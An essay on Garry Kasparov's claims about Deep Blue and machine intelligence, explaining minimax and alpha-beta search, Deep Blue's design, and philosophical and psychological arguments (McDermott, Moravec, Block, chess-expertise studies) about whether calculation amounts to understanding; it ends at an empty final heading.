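# Garry Kasparov on machine intelligence and brute force

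## How Deep Blue chose its moves, and what researchers had hoped chess would show

Garry Kasparov was world chess champion from 1985 to 2000. In May 1997 he lost a six-game match to IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, and he has written and spoken about machine intelligence ever since. His best-known claims are that Deep Blue was no more intelligent than an alarm clock, that calculating moves differs from understanding chess, and that machines are strong where people are weak. He has also argued that his defeat ended a line of research and did little to advance artificial intelligence (AI). How sound these claims are depends on how Deep Blue chose its moves and on what researchers had expected a machine that could beat the champion to be like.

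Kasparov and Deep Blue played two matches. In Philadelphia in February 1996, Kasparov lost the first game but recovered to win the match 4–2. An improved Deep Blue won the rematch in New York in May 1997 by 3½–2½. Kasparov's title was not at stake, but it was the first match he had ever lost, as Christopher Chabris pointed out in *Brave New Chess World*.

Kasparov has written about these games several times. In *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, a 1996 essay for TIME magazine, he described a pawn sacrifice by the machine that struck him as wonderfully human, though he ended by calling its intelligence weird, inefficient and inflexible. After his defeat, he asked in *IBM Owes Mankind a Rematch* (1997), also for TIME, whether artificial intelligence must copy human thinking or whether only the result counts. The alarm clock comparison comes from *The Chess Master and the Computer*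 (2010), an essay for The New York Review of Books in which he regretted that programmers had given up trying to make machines play like people. *Deep Thinking* (2017) is his book about the matches and computer chess. In *Chess, a Drosophila of reasoning* (2018), an editorial for the journal Science, he credited AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game, with "superior understanding".

### What chess was supposed to show

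The drosophila in that last title is the fruit fly, which geneticists breed as a simple model of heredity. Long before computers could play chess, people hoped to use the game in the same way, as a simple model of thought. Kasparov notes that the psychologist Alfred Binet studied strong players in the late 19th century, hoping to learn how people think. Computers gave researchers another method, which was to build a chess player and see what playing required.

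In *Cybernetics*, his 1948 book on control and communication in animals and machines, Norbert Wiener asked whether skill at chess marks "an essential difference between the potentialities of the machine and the mind". He thought a machine that looked two or three moves ahead might well match most people but would almost certainly lose to any careful and proficient player.

Two years later Claude Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, set out how to write such a program. Chess suited him because its rules and goal are sharply defined, because it is hard but not hopelessly so, and because people generally believe that playing it well takes thinking. Shannon argued that if a program played well, people would therefore have to either admit that mechanised thinking is possible or narrow what they mean by "thinking". Some later narrowed it. The historian Nathan Ensmenger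 (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, quotes the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's reaction to Deep Blue: "My God, I used to think chess required thought."

In *Chess* (1953), Alan Turing instead examined his own thinking while he played and simplified it into a set of rules. He tested the rules in a game against a weak player, who won. Turing called the system "a caricature of my own play". According to the philosopher Jack Copeland, who wrote an introduction to the essay, Turing expected chess programming to contribute to the study of how people think.

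Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote that with a successful chess machine "one would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual ...". Ensmenger reports that in 1958 Simon and his colleague Allen Newell insisted that a program should not only make good moves but make them for the right reasons, as a deliberate simulation of human thought.

In 2010 Kasparov described the pioneers' dream as a computer that played "like a human, with human creativity and intuition". This is fair to Turing and Simon but less fair to Shannon, who did not propose to design the strategy "in our own image". Shannon wrote that a computer is strong in speed and accuracy but weak in analysis and recognition, so it should calculate far more than people do. He thought its chief weakness was that it would not learn from its mistakes. Turing believed that a program could learn, in a limited way,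 by trying different values for the pieces and keeping whichever gave the best results.

### Search, evaluation and minimax

Shannon's plan is still the easiest way to understand how Deep Blue worked. The program starts from the position on the board, lists every legal move, then every legal reply to each of those, and so on. This process is called search, and the branching set of positions it produces is called a tree. Programmers measure a tree's depth in half-moves, or plies, each of which is one player's turn. A program that followed every line to the end of the game would play perfectly, but Shannon calculated that this would take far too long. A game of 40 moves allows about 10¹²⁰ variations, and a machine that checked one every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

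So the program has to stop early and estimate which side is better off, using an evaluation function, a formula that turns a position into a number. In Shannon's example, a queen counts 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. Each weak pawn subtracts half a point, each legal move adds a tenth of a point, and the program subtracts Black's total from White's. If White has a rook where Black has a bishop (+2), one more weak pawn than Black (−0.5) and five fewer legal moves (−0.5), the position scores +1, a slight edge for White.

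Minimax is the rule the program uses to choose a move from these scores. High scores favour White and low scores favour Black, so the program assumes White will always choose the highest available score and Black the lowest. In a simple example, White has only two moves, A and B, and Black has two replies to each.

| White's move | Score after Black's first reply | Score after Black's second reply | Value of the move to White |
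|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +3 | +1 |
| B | −2 | no need to look | −2 or lower |

After A, Black will pick the reply that leads to +1 rather than +3, so A is worth +1. After B, the first reply gives −2, so B is worth at most −2 to White, whatever the other reply scores. A is better than that, so the program can play A without evaluating the last position.

This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, gives the same answer as the full calculation. Ensmenger writes that Newell, Simon and Clifford Shaw added it to minimax in 1958. Several others, including the AI pioneer John McCarthy, appear to have thought of it at about the same time.

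With about 35 legal moves a turn, six half-moves produce 35⁶ lines, or about 1.8 billion. If the program looks at the best move first at every point, pruning cuts this to 2 × 35³ − 1, or about 86,000. Perfect pruning therefore lets a program search roughly twice as deep with the same amount of computation. At a depth of twelve half-moves, a machine that scored 200 million positions a second would need more than 500 years without pruning, and about 18 seconds with perfect pruning. No program orders its moves perfectly, but a good ordering keeps much of the gain. "Brute force", in the sense of choosing a move by examining very many continuations at high speed, therefore already includes a clever shortcut, and Deep Blue could not have come close to Kasparov's level on speed alone.

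Even with pruning, a program that stops after a fixed number of half-moves may stop in the middle of an exchange. If White has just captured a queen and Black is about to recapture, the formula scores White as a queen ahead. Shannon called a program that followed every line to the same depth "type A", and he expected it to be slow and weak. He preferred "type B", which would follow captures and checks until the position was quiet and would drop unpromising moves early. Strong human players are also extremely selective. In an experiment by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, which Shannon cites, a master considered 44 positions in all before choosing a move.

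The advice to follow forcing lines to a quiet position proved sound. Dropping unpromising moves was much riskier because, as Shannon himself had warned, a move that looks like a blunder sometimes wins. Cray Blitz, which won the 1983 world computer championship, began as a selective program. *Computer Chess and Search* (Marsland, 1991) reports that the time saved was often not worth the risk, and that a faster computer let the program do without selection. Belle, a special-purpose machine from Bell Laboratories, had won an earlier championship so convincingly that Marsland called it perhaps the best evidence yet that deeper search more than makes up for missing chess knowledge. He added that AI researchers were still reluctant to accept the idea.

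Minimax also succeeded for a practical reason, which Ensmenger observes: a minimax program played better as soon as it ran on a faster computer. Few other branches of AI in the 1970s could show such steady progress.

### Inside Deep Blue

Deep Blue took this approach about as far as the hardware of the 1990s allowed. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Feng-hsiung Hsu (1999) recalled that one of his original goals with Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, was to see what would happen if he made a machine like Belle a thousand times faster.

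The 1997 machine was an IBM supercomputer with 30 nodes, each holding 16 special chess chips, for a total of 480. Each chip had its own circuits for generating moves, evaluating positions and controlling an alpha-beta search. Slides from Hot Chips, a conference for chip designers, give the system's average speed as 200 million positions a second, the figure that Kasparov and most others repeat. *Deep Blue*, a 2002 paper by Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Hsu, puts the average during the match lower, at about 126 million, since the speed varied with the type of position. At that rate, a three-minute search covered more than 20 billion positions. In an interview three weeks after the 1996 match, which Horgan published as *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, Campbell said that nobody in the mid-1950s would have guessed that it took 100 million positions a second to come close to the world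 champion.

Chung-Jen Tan, the team's manager, told Horgan that Deep Blue examined all possible moves to a depth of twelve half-moves and followed some lines further. According to the 2002 paper, these were the critical lines, especially those in which one side has a single good reply and a mistake would be decisive. In Shannon's terms, Deep Blue combined a type A search of the first twelve half-moves with a type B search beyond them.

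The evaluation function also did far more than count pieces. By its builders' account, it recognised roughly 8,000 patterns on the board. The team set most of the patterns' values by hand. For its first moves, Deep Blue used an opening book of about 4,000 positions, which the American grandmaster Joel Benjamin prepared with the help of other grandmasters.

"Brute force" is therefore only half right as a description of Deep Blue. It fits the scale of the search, which differed greatly from the way people play, with 20 billion positions for one move against de Groot's 44. It also fits Hsu's original goal of a thousandfold increase in speed. But the phrase is misleading if it suggests that the machine had no knowledge of chess. The design philosophy on the Hot Chips slides begins with "Chip speed is secondary", and the designers' stated aim was to build in every evaluation term from the chess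 books, along with terms to deal with every known weakness of computers. In his 1996 essay Kasparov had called computers "notoriously materialistic" because they judged a position mainly by who had more pieces. That description leaves out most of the 1997 machine's evaluation function.

Deep Blue's knowledge came from engineers and grandmasters, though. They chose the patterns, decided how much each should count and entered the openings; Deep Blue did not work these out by playing. Hoane told Horgan that techniques that tried to mimic human judgment had "failed miserably" and that "we still don't know how to do that at all". Tan said, "This chess project is not AI." He said programmers had got much better results once they treated chess as a problem of pure computation, and he thought people call a problem AI only until they understand it.

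## Was Deep Blue intelligent? Kasparov's comparison with an alarm clock

Kasparov compared Deep Blue with an alarm clock in 2010, thirteen years after he lost to it. While he was still playing against it, he had said more than once that he saw signs of intelligence in its moves.

### Kasparov's verdicts from 1996 to 2010

The pawn sacrifice that impressed Kasparov came in the first game in Philadelphia, on 10 February 1996. Deep Blue, playing White, pushed a pawn to a square where he could easily take it. He saw no forced way for White to win the pawn back. But the move broke up Kasparov's pawns and opened the board while his king was somewhat exposed, and he sensed that White would probably recover the pawn and have the better position. Kasparov wrote that he might have played the move himself. He had believed that a computer never would, because computers could not see the long-term effects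 of a change in pawn structure. He felt he could smell "a new kind of intelligence across the table".

The Spokesman-Review reported in February 1996 that Frederic Friedel, Kasparov's computer adviser, also saw "elements of strategic understanding" in the machine's play. Herbert Simon agreed that the machine showed some intelligence. In Simon's view, any computer that solves problems selectively thinks to some degree.

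Kasparov later learned that Deep Blue had found the move by calculating every line as far as the recovery of the pawn, six moves later. Six moves by each player make twelve half-moves, the depth to which Tan said the machine examined all possible moves. Kasparov would have given up the pawn for a long-term advantage, but Deep Blue gave it up because it calculated that it would get it back. Kasparov asked whether a computer that plays his move "for completely different reasons" has made an intelligent move, and he left the question open.

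The discovery also helped him win the match. In one game he slightly changed the order of moves in a well-known opening. Deep Blue could not relate the new position to similar ones in its database, so it had to start calculating, and it found no good plan. He wrote that a person would have judged the change meaningless and moved on.

Two days before the 1997 rematch, Kasparov had to explain at a press conference what he had meant by a new kind of intelligence. HackerNoon's *Machines That Play (Post Deep Blue)* quotes his answer from Goodman and Keene's book *Man versus Machine*. He said "we can hardly call it intelligence", because people take intelligence to be something like their own minds. But he then supposed that he used 90% intuition and judgement and 10% calculation, while Deep Blue used 95% computation and 5% built-in chess knowledge. If they still agreed on 80% of the moves, he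 thought, people should perhaps speak of "some sort of artificial intelligence". This comes close to answering the question he had left open a year earlier, since it suggests that the difference in reasons would matter less if the moves matched often enough.

Kasparov judged Deep Blue most generously after the second game of the rematch, which he lost. Deep Blue had turned down a position that offered a decisive short-term advantage, and he saw in this "a very human sense of danger". He thought the moment might be worth a Nobel Prize, and wrote that even weeks later no other program could evaluate the position correctly. Joel Benjamin, the grandmaster who had prepared Deep Blue's openings, said that any human grandmaster would have been proud to play White's side of that game.

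Deep Blue played less impressively at the end of the game. It blundered, and Kasparov could have drawn by sacrificing a piece. He resigned instead because he overestimated the machine's calculation, the one skill he was sure it had, and assumed it would not have missed the draw.

By August he had a different explanation for the machine's play. The Croatian news agency Hina reported that he called the match a scam and said that four grandmasters, including Benjamin, had interfered in it. The accusation undercuts his earlier praise, since moves chosen by people would not show that the machine was intelligent.

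In 2010 Kasparov wrote that Deep Blue was "only intelligent the way your programmable alarm clock is intelligent". He added that losing to a $10 million alarm clock had not made him feel any better. He still credited people with the victory, calling it a human achievement by IBM's team, but he did not repeat his suspicion that the grandmasters had chosen the moves. When he went through the games with modern chess engines for his 2017 book, he found that Deep Blue had not played as well as everyone had believed at the time. He told Sean O'Neill (2017), in *We don't need to lose out to machines, says the man who did*, that this made him feel even worse about his own play.

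### Intelligence as result and as process

Kasparov explained the comparison in an interview with Elena Holodny (2017) for Business Insider, *Kasparov on interplay between machine learning and humans*. He said that people argue past one another because some judge whether a machine is intelligent by its results and others by the process that produces them.

1. Judged by its results, Deep Blue was intelligent, because it played chess at grandmaster level.
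2. Its process was to examine positions at enormous speed.
3. That process tells us nothing about how human intelligence works.
4. A process that tells us nothing about human intelligence is not an intelligent one.
5. So, judged by its process, Deep Blue was no more intelligent than an alarm clock.

Kasparov did not state the fourth step, but his conclusion does not follow without something like it. It is also the weakest part of the argument. Turing and Simon had hoped that a chess program would teach them about human thought, and Deep Blue did not fulfil that hope. That made Deep Blue a poor tool for psychologists, but it does not show that the machine was unintelligent, because an animal or an alien could be very clever without teaching us anything about ourselves.

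Kasparov gave both verdicts in his other interviews that year too. In *Garry Kasparov on AI, Chess, and the Future of Creativity*, he told Tyler Cowen (2017) that Deep Blue "was anything but intelligent", then immediately granted that it was intelligent by its output. In an article for Fortune, Kasparov (2017) called the machine "conclusive proof" that computers could surpass people in complex cognitive tasks, which does not fit his comparison with an alarm clock. Fortune (2018) later quoted him as saying that beating human opponents "is not about making the machine intelligent", only about making it faster.

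His view of creativity is harder to reconcile with the alarm clock comparison. In 2017 Bennie Mols, in *Adding Humanity to Smart Machines*, asked him whether machines can be creative. Kasparov again distinguished process from result, but this time he took a side. He said "the result is everything", so machines can be creative, and people should not be too demanding about the process. If a good enough result makes a machine creative, it is hard to see why it should not also make one intelligent.

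These remarks would be consistent if Kasparov was answering two different questions: what Deep Blue revealed about the human mind, and what machines can do for people. For the first, the process mattered, and his answer was "nothing". For the second, only the result mattered, and he told Holodny that we should accept that machines decide differently and "rather look at the result". On this reading, the alarm clock comparison means only that Deep Blue was no use for studying human thought. It leaves open whether the machine was intelligent in some way of its own.

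### How far the comparison holds

Deep Blue and an alarm clock both carry out instructions that people wrote, and both do a single job that people chose for them. Kasparov told Mols, "Machines have instructions; humans have purpose."

Deep Blue and an alarm clock differ in how their instructions lead to what they do. An alarm set for seven rings at seven, and you could write down everything the clock will do for the next year. Nobody could have written down Deep Blue's moves in advance, because each one depended on what its opponent had just played, and the machine chose it by comparing billions of positions that might follow. Asked about a particular move, Murray Campbell, one of its builders, said that people could follow some of the lines but "can never know for sure exactly why it did what it did", HackerNoon reports.

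But being hard to predict is not enough to make a machine intelligent, since dice are hard to predict too. In the usual telling of the 1997 match, a bug in game 1 led Deep Blue to play an arbitrary move, which Kasparov took for a sign of very deep calculation. If so, he read great intelligence into a move that had no reason behind it.

The details of the story are disputed. Time's *Did Deep Blue Beat Kasparov Because of a System Glitch?* places the random move in game 2 and links it to Kasparov's suspicion that IBM had cheated, but says only that the move "may have been" a glitch. Kasparov's own essay, written two weeks after the match, fits neither version well. He wrote that his strategy had worked perfectly in game 1 and that game 2 shook him. In game 2 he admired how the machine refused an immediate gain and reached a winning position, which a single random choice would not fully explain.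 It is therefore uncertain how much the fault affected him.

Even if the story is true, it does not make Deep Blue more like an alarm clock. The arbitrary move was a fault because Deep Blue normally chose its moves by working out which led to the best position. An alarm clock never compares alternatives. Kasparov's comparison obscures this large difference, though the difference may not be enough to justify calling Deep Blue intelligent.

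### Unintelligent parts and familiar mechanisms

The computer scientist Drew McDermott (1997) answered this sort of dismissal in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* within days of the match, long before Kasparov made the alarm clock comparison. A year earlier he had told his students that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players. He agreed that Deep Blue was not really intelligent, but because it was so narrow. It could win a game of chess but could not recognise a chess piece, pick one up or talk about the game it had just won.

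He rejected the more popular reason for calling Deep Blue unintelligent, that it only searched "blindly" through millions of moves. He argued that any real explanation of intelligence has to break it down into smaller steps that are not themselves intelligent, because any intelligent step would still need explaining. Each of the brain's billions of neurons performs operations that are not intelligent on their own. If we ever build a truly intelligent computer, its calculations will look just as blind as Deep Blue's.

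McDermott then asked how people know that grandmasters don't work just as mechanically. Suppose a grandmaster's skill comes mostly from comparing the position on the board with 10,000 positions he has studied. The right one occurs to him, and we call this insight because he is unaware of the comparing. If a computer did the same, we would see it check all 10,000 positions and call the process laborious. McDermott did not think grandmasters search as Deep Blue does, but he argued that introspection cannot settle the question, calling it "a lousy way to theorize" about thinking.

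This is a good reply to anyone who says that Deep Blue cannot have been intelligent because it was only calculating, but it does not show that Deep Blue was intelligent. An alarm clock also consists of unintelligent parts. Intelligence depends on how the parts work together and what they can do as a whole. McDermott called Deep Blue only "a 'little bit' intelligent", because it knew a great deal about an incredibly narrow area. He is better known for another remark in the same article, that denying Deep Blue thinks about chess is like denying that an airplane flies because it does not flap its wings.

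In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) noted that Kasparov had reported signs of a mind in the machine during both matches, and asked who could be a better judge. Deep Blue's builders saw no intelligence in it. EBSCO's *Deep Blue Beats Kasparov in Chess* likewise counts Hsu among the majority who denied that the victory showed true artificial intelligence. Moravec found the builders' view unsurprising, because they knew every part of the mechanism but did not understand chess well enough to appreciate how different its play was from that of other programs. He noted that a brain does not look intelligent under a microscope either, and predicted that the engineers who know advanced robots most intimately "will be the last to admit they have real minds".

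Kasparov's change of mind in 1996 fits this prediction closely. He saw intelligence in the pawn sacrifice until he learned how the machine had found it, and then he felt reassured. Moravec would say that the explanation stopped Kasparov from seeing something real. But people also give up an impression when they find out it was wrong, and this one was partly wrong. Kasparov had thought the machine was judging the long-term value of a pawn structure, and it was not. He later thought it could not have missed a draw, but it had. His impressions are good evidence that Deep Blue's moves were strong and surprising, but much weaker evidence of how it chose them.

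Moravec made a more careful version of the point in *Ripples and Puddles* (2000), writing that huge searches "can sometimes function like human deep processes". His examples include the Logic Theorist of 1956, a program by Newell, Simon and Shaw that used massive searches to find proofs about as good as a novice logician's. On this view, a search can serve the same function as human intuition without resembling it, as happened with the pawn.

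### Moving the goalposts

A third objection is that people change what they mean by intelligence whenever a machine catches up. The computer scientist Larry Tesler's *CV* dates his saying "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet" to about 1970. Tesler was talking about human pride, though people often misquote the line as a remark about artificial intelligence. His point was that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they conclude that whatever a machine or an animal can do can't be intelligence. The philosopher Tim van Gelder made a similar charge about the 1997 match in *Into the Deep Blue Yonder*. He wrote that humanity's "spin-doctors" had a "face-saving interpretation" ready before the match ended.

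Kasparov knew Tesler's saying and agreed with it. When O'Neill quoted it and asked which tasks machines would take over next, Kasparov chose medical diagnosis. He said that once computers did it well, people would call the software a fancy tool rather than AI, "as Tesler predicted". He did not apply this to his own remarks about a chess computer, which he had called a new kind of intelligence when he was beating it and an alarm clock after it had beaten him.

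In his defence, Kasparov did not invent the demand for the right kind of process after his defeat. Newell and Simon had insisted in 1958 that a program should make good moves for the right reasons, and Kasparov wrote in 1996, just after winning, that computers do not understand chess. He later changed his mind about how much he was willing to call intelligence without such understanding. Garson's *Quote*, a history of these sayings, lists an anonymous version from 1985 that describes his case better than Tesler's does: "If you understand how it works, it isn't AI".

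### Block's look-up machine

The best support for Kasparov comes from a 1981 thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block argued that behaviour alone can never prove intelligence. He imagined a machine that holds typed conversations of up to an hour. Its programmers have listed every possible conversation of that length in which one side's replies are all sensible. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the person answers, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on.

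Such a machine would always reply sensibly, but Block said it would have "the intelligence of a toaster", because a programmer would have thought of every clever remark beforehand. Nobody could build it, since with 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences to choose from and 100 sentences in an hour, the list would need 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries. Block replied that this does not matter. If intelligence simply meant behaving sensibly, then even an imaginary machine that did so would be intelligent, and this one plainly is not.

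He also gave a chess example, in which Jones plays two grandmasters at once, with Black against the first and White against the second. Jones copies the first grandmaster's opening move in his game with the second, then copies the second's reply in his game with the first, and continues this way to the end. He seems to play brilliantly, but the grandmasters are playing each other.

Block's argument supports Kasparov's view by giving him the principle that the way a machine produces its moves can count against its intelligence. It also fits Kasparov's remark that Deep Blue's victory was a human achievement. Some of Deep Blue's moves were echoes of this kind, because when it played from its opening book, it was repeating choices that Benjamin and other grandmasters had made for it.

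Deep Blue did not look up most of its moves, however. To play a whole game that way, a machine would need a stored reply for every position it might meet, and in his 2010 essay Kasparov put the number of legal positions at 10⁴⁰. Nobody could store that many replies, so Deep Blue had to search. Its programmers had not thought of its best moves beforehand, and none of them could have beaten Kasparov. Block himself wrote that if the makers of an intelligent machine give it general ways of solving problems and learning, "the intelligence it exhibits is its own".

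Block also rejected the idea that a mind has to work like ours. He imagined Martians who behave just as people do but whose minds process information differently, and said it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call them unintelligent. This counts against the unstated step in Kasparov's argument. A process can show that a machine isn't intelligent if it merely repeats other people's answers, but not just because it differs from ours.

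Block discusses a different test of process from Newell and Simon, who thought the task of intelligence was to prevent a search from growing out of control. Deep Blue passes this test only in part, because pruning slows the growth of its search but leaves it exponential. Block points out that human thinking may do no better, in which case a stricter test would rule out people too.

Deep Blue therefore falls between Block's machine and a machine with an intelligence of its own. It had a general method for solving problems, but it did not learn, and people had set most of the values it used to judge a position. Block thought that real intelligence needs "richness" in how a system handles information, though he admitted that he could not say much about what that richness was. Kasparov said Deep Blue lacked understanding.

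## Calculation, understanding and Moravec's paradox

Kasparov usually uses "understanding" to mean judging a position by its patterns and long-term features, without working out concrete moves. In his 2010 essay, he argued that judging "a small handful of moves" correctly in this way is far more important in human chess than searching deeper and deeper, as computers do.

In a 2017 article for Fortune, Kasparov wrote that Deep Blue could look at 200 million positions a second and he could look at two or three, "and yet we competed equally". If the machine examined so many more positions and only just won, Kasparov must have chosen or judged his far better.

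The inference is reasonable, but the ratio makes the gap look larger than it was. With 35 legal moves a turn and perfect pruning, each extra half-move of depth multiplies the work by about six. A machine 100 million times faster therefore searches only about ten half-moves deeper.

Deep Blue examined all possible moves to a depth of only twelve half-moves, but Kasparov could see further along a single line. At the 1999 Hoogovens tournament in the Netherlands, in what he thinks may be his best tournament game, he pictured the winning position against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov fifteen moves ahead, or about thirty half-moves. In a 2017 Talks at Google conversation with Demis Hassabis, head of the AI company DeepMind, Kasparov said he had not seen every line, but the final position came to him like lightning. He had given up so much material that he had to calculate rather than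 rely on general judgement.

Yet Kasparov missed a shorter win, and Topalov missed a defence that would have led to an endgame he could probably have held. Kasparov had calculated one line very deeply but overlooked something near its start. Deep Blue's great advantage over a person was therefore completeness more than depth, since it checked nearly every move within its search range.

By Kasparov's account, even world champions differ in how much they rely on calculation and how much on understanding. Answering an audience question at the 2017 talk, he said that in a given position he would probably calculate as deeply as he could, while his old rival Anatoly Karpov would look for a move that needed no calculation. On this description, Kasparov's approach resembles the machine's more than Karpov's does.

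### What Deep Blue did not understand

Kasparov also uses "understanding" in two other senses. One is the ability to explain why a move is good or bad. He told Hassabis that when he asks talented young players why a move was a mistake, they recite a long line from the computer and do not see what more he could want. The other is awareness of the game. He wrote in Fortune that Deep Blue "didn't understand chess, or even know it was playing chess".

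Deep Blue certainly had no awareness of the game. But awareness does little for a player's strength, since every beginner has it.

Deep Blue could not explain its moves either, although it logged the computations behind them. McDermott wrote that chess masters could read these logs perfectly well, and that IBM therefore refused to give them to Kasparov during the match. He compared handing them over to bugging the room where Kasparov discussed strategy with his assistants. But a log of lines and scores is much like what the young players recite, and it lacks the general reason that Kasparov asks them for.

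Deep Blue could judge a position to some extent without searching ahead, because its evaluation function could score the patterns on the board. This judgement was not good enough to trust on its own, so the machine compensated by judging billions of positions instead of a few.

Kasparov's own judgement often comes without an explanation. A member of DeepMind's Go team asked him how people can play so well while examining so few positions. He replied that a strong player looks at one or two options, then asked himself how the player knows they are the best and answered, "I don't know." Sometimes a position "smells" wrong to him and he cannot say why. The ability to give reasons therefore cannot be the test of understanding in his main sense of the word, since he sometimes cannot give them himself.

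### How strong players choose their moves

Psychologists have studied whether strong players depend more on judgement than on search. Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud while they chose a move. His subjects included the world champions Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe and much weaker players. The grandmasters found better moves than the players a class or two below them, but they did not search much deeper or consider many more moves. This fits Kasparov's view well. De Groot's work also suggests that Kasparov's figure of two or three positions a second is too high. At that rate he would consider 360 to 540 positions in three minutes, whereas de Groot's master considered 44 before moving.

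William Chase and Herbert Simon looked for the source of this better judgement in *Perception in Chess* (1973). They showed a chess position for five seconds to a master, a good amateur and a beginner, then asked each to rebuild it from memory. When the position came from the middle of a real game and had about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the amateur about 8 and the beginner about 4. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared. The master had remembered the real positions better by seeing familiar groups of pieces where the beginner saw separate ones, not by having a better memory in general. Simon later estimated that a master knows between 10,000 and 100,000 such groups.

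The experiment was very small, with only one player at each level. Simon and Fernand Gobet later pooled the results of many similar experiments and found that masters do remember random positions slightly better than weaker players, probably because a few familiar patterns turn up by chance. The pooled results still showed a large difference for real positions.

Gobet and Simon also used Kasparov as evidence. In the 1980s and early 1990s he played several matches against teams of strong players, facing all the members of a team at once, which left him only a fraction of the usual time for each move. His performance fell by only about 100 rating points, so he was still playing at the level of a top grandmaster. Gobet and Simon concluded in 1996 that recognising patterns contributes much more to skill at this level than looking ahead does.

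Other experiments suggest that search is more important. Dennis Holding and Robert Reynolds (1982) briefly showed players semi-random positions. The stronger players remembered these no better than the weaker ones but still chose better moves, which memory for familiar patterns cannot easily explain. Guillermo Campitelli and Gobet (2004) gave players harder tactical problems than de Groot had used, and found that the better players searched more and deeper. Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst (2003) compared grandmasters' games at different speeds and found more serious blunders in the fast ones, so extra time for calculation evidently helps.

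Kasparov is therefore right that strong players differ most visibly from weaker ones in what they notice, and that they need very little search. But they are also better at searching, and they search more when a position requires it, as Kasparov did against Topalov.

McDermott's doubts about introspection apply to the numbers players report. He wrote that a spoken word just sounds familiar, and nobody can tell by introspection what calculations the brain made to recognise it. Kasparov's figure of "two or three" positions a second, like the reports of de Groot's players, counts only conscious steps. The memory experiments and the team matches are better evidence because they measure what players can do rather than what they notice themselves doing.

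Hans Moravec estimated in 1988 that a brain performs the equivalent of about ten trillion calculations a second. If even a small share of these go into judging a chess position, a grandmaster's glance at the board involves an enormous amount of hidden computation, though not the kind of search that Deep Blue did.

### Moravec's paradox and Kasparov's version of it

Moravec's work on robots that could see led him to both his estimate and the paradox now named after him. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he wrote that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them "the skills of a one-year-old when it comes to perception and mobility".

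Moravec explained this by evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made them so good at it that it feels effortless. In *The Universal Robot*, an essay from 1991, he estimated that a computer would need a billion calculations a second just to match the retina's detection of edges and motion. That was the full power of a Cray 2, one of the fastest supercomputers of the day. Rational thought of the kind used in chess is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. The parts of the brain that handle it are poorly organised, and in absolute terms people are not very good at it, which they did not notice until they had computers to compete with.

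Moravec judged that the average computer of about 1990 was roughly equal to a person at chess and proving theorems, a million times better at arithmetic, and a million times worse at perception and movement.

Kasparov took the idea from Diego Rasskin-Gutman's *Chess Metaphors*, which he reviewed in 2010, and stated it much more broadly. He wrote that in chess, "as in so many things", computers are good where humans are weak, and vice versa. Hassabis (2017) gave another version in *Demis Hassabis reviews “Deep Thinking”*, writing that computers do calculations that people find incredibly hard but fail at common-sense tasks that people find easy.

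Kasparov's version of the paradox loses both the surprise and the explanation of Moravec's. Moravec's claim was surprising because a toddler's skills turned out to be harder to build than a mathematician's, which reversed the usual order of difficulty, whereas it isn't paradoxical for two players to have different strengths. Evolution may account for the difference between seeing and playing chess, but it doesn't account for the difference between tactics and strategy, since both belong to chess and people have had no longer to evolve one than the other.

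A defender of Kasparov could reply that strategy depends on recognising patterns, and that the brain does this with its ancient machinery for seeing. The experiments by Chase and Simon partly support this. But people would still be relying on an ability that evolved for seeing, not for strategy, and machines surpassed them without seeing well. By 2010, Kasparov himself wrote, a $50 program would crush most grandmasters in whole games, which require strategy.

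The paradox gave Kasparov the idea for Advanced Chess, in which each player consults a computer during the game. He tried it against Topalov in 1998 and drew 3–3, a month after beating him 4–0 without computers. He concluded that the computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

This result is awkward for the view that judgement matters most. If Kasparov's account is right, much of his superiority over another leading grandmaster came from the skill computers are best at. But the match was short, and both players were new to the format and had little time to consult their machines.

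### Skills that people cannot put into words

In their 2017 conversation, Hassabis suggested a different explanation of the paradox. To build a program like Deep Blue by hand, programmers must understand a skill clearly enough to write it down as rules. People can see, and can ride bicycles, without knowing how they do it, so they cannot write the rules. Kasparov agreed and concluded that machines will do better than people at anything people know how to do, because people can communicate it. For him, the big question was whether machines could ever do the "things that we do without knowing how we do them".

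This explanation fits Kasparov's version of the paradox better than the evolutionary one does. Tactics are easy to spell out, since a programmer can tell a machine to list the moves, follow the captures and count the pieces. Strategic judgement, like riding a bicycle, is hard to put into words. Kasparov cannot say how he knows which two moves deserve attention, and the grandmasters who advised IBM could pass on only the part of their judgement that they could describe.

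But a program can sometimes get the same result without copying the skill. Deep Blue made its 1996 pawn sacrifice using a calculation that anyone could follow, in place of a judgement that nobody had managed to write down. The difficulty of writing rules therefore limits what programmers can copy from people, but it doesn't necessarily limit what their machines can achieve.

It also limits only hand-built programs. A learning system finds patterns in examples, so nobody has to describe the patterns first. Kasparov's example in Fortune was Google Translate, which improves by processing vast numbers of real sentences, without using the grammar rules students learn.

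Hassabis asked Kasparov whether he would be surprised if a learning system ever beat a hand-built one at chess. Kasparov didn't answer directly, but said that this would be "another level of experiment" and that chess engines were no longer primitive brute force. Within months, the learning system AlphaZero beat a hand-built engine. ChessBase's *Hassabis on chess and AI* (2026) describes AlphaZero as the program on which all modern chess engines are based.

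Learning systems surprised Moravec too. He had expected advanced AI to consist of modules hand-programmed for particular tasks, he said in an interview that the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 summarised in *汉斯·莫拉维克：AI预言成真，但人类可能无法控制神经网络* (2026). Instead, neural networks developed their abilities from data.

### Walking, faces and objects in 2026

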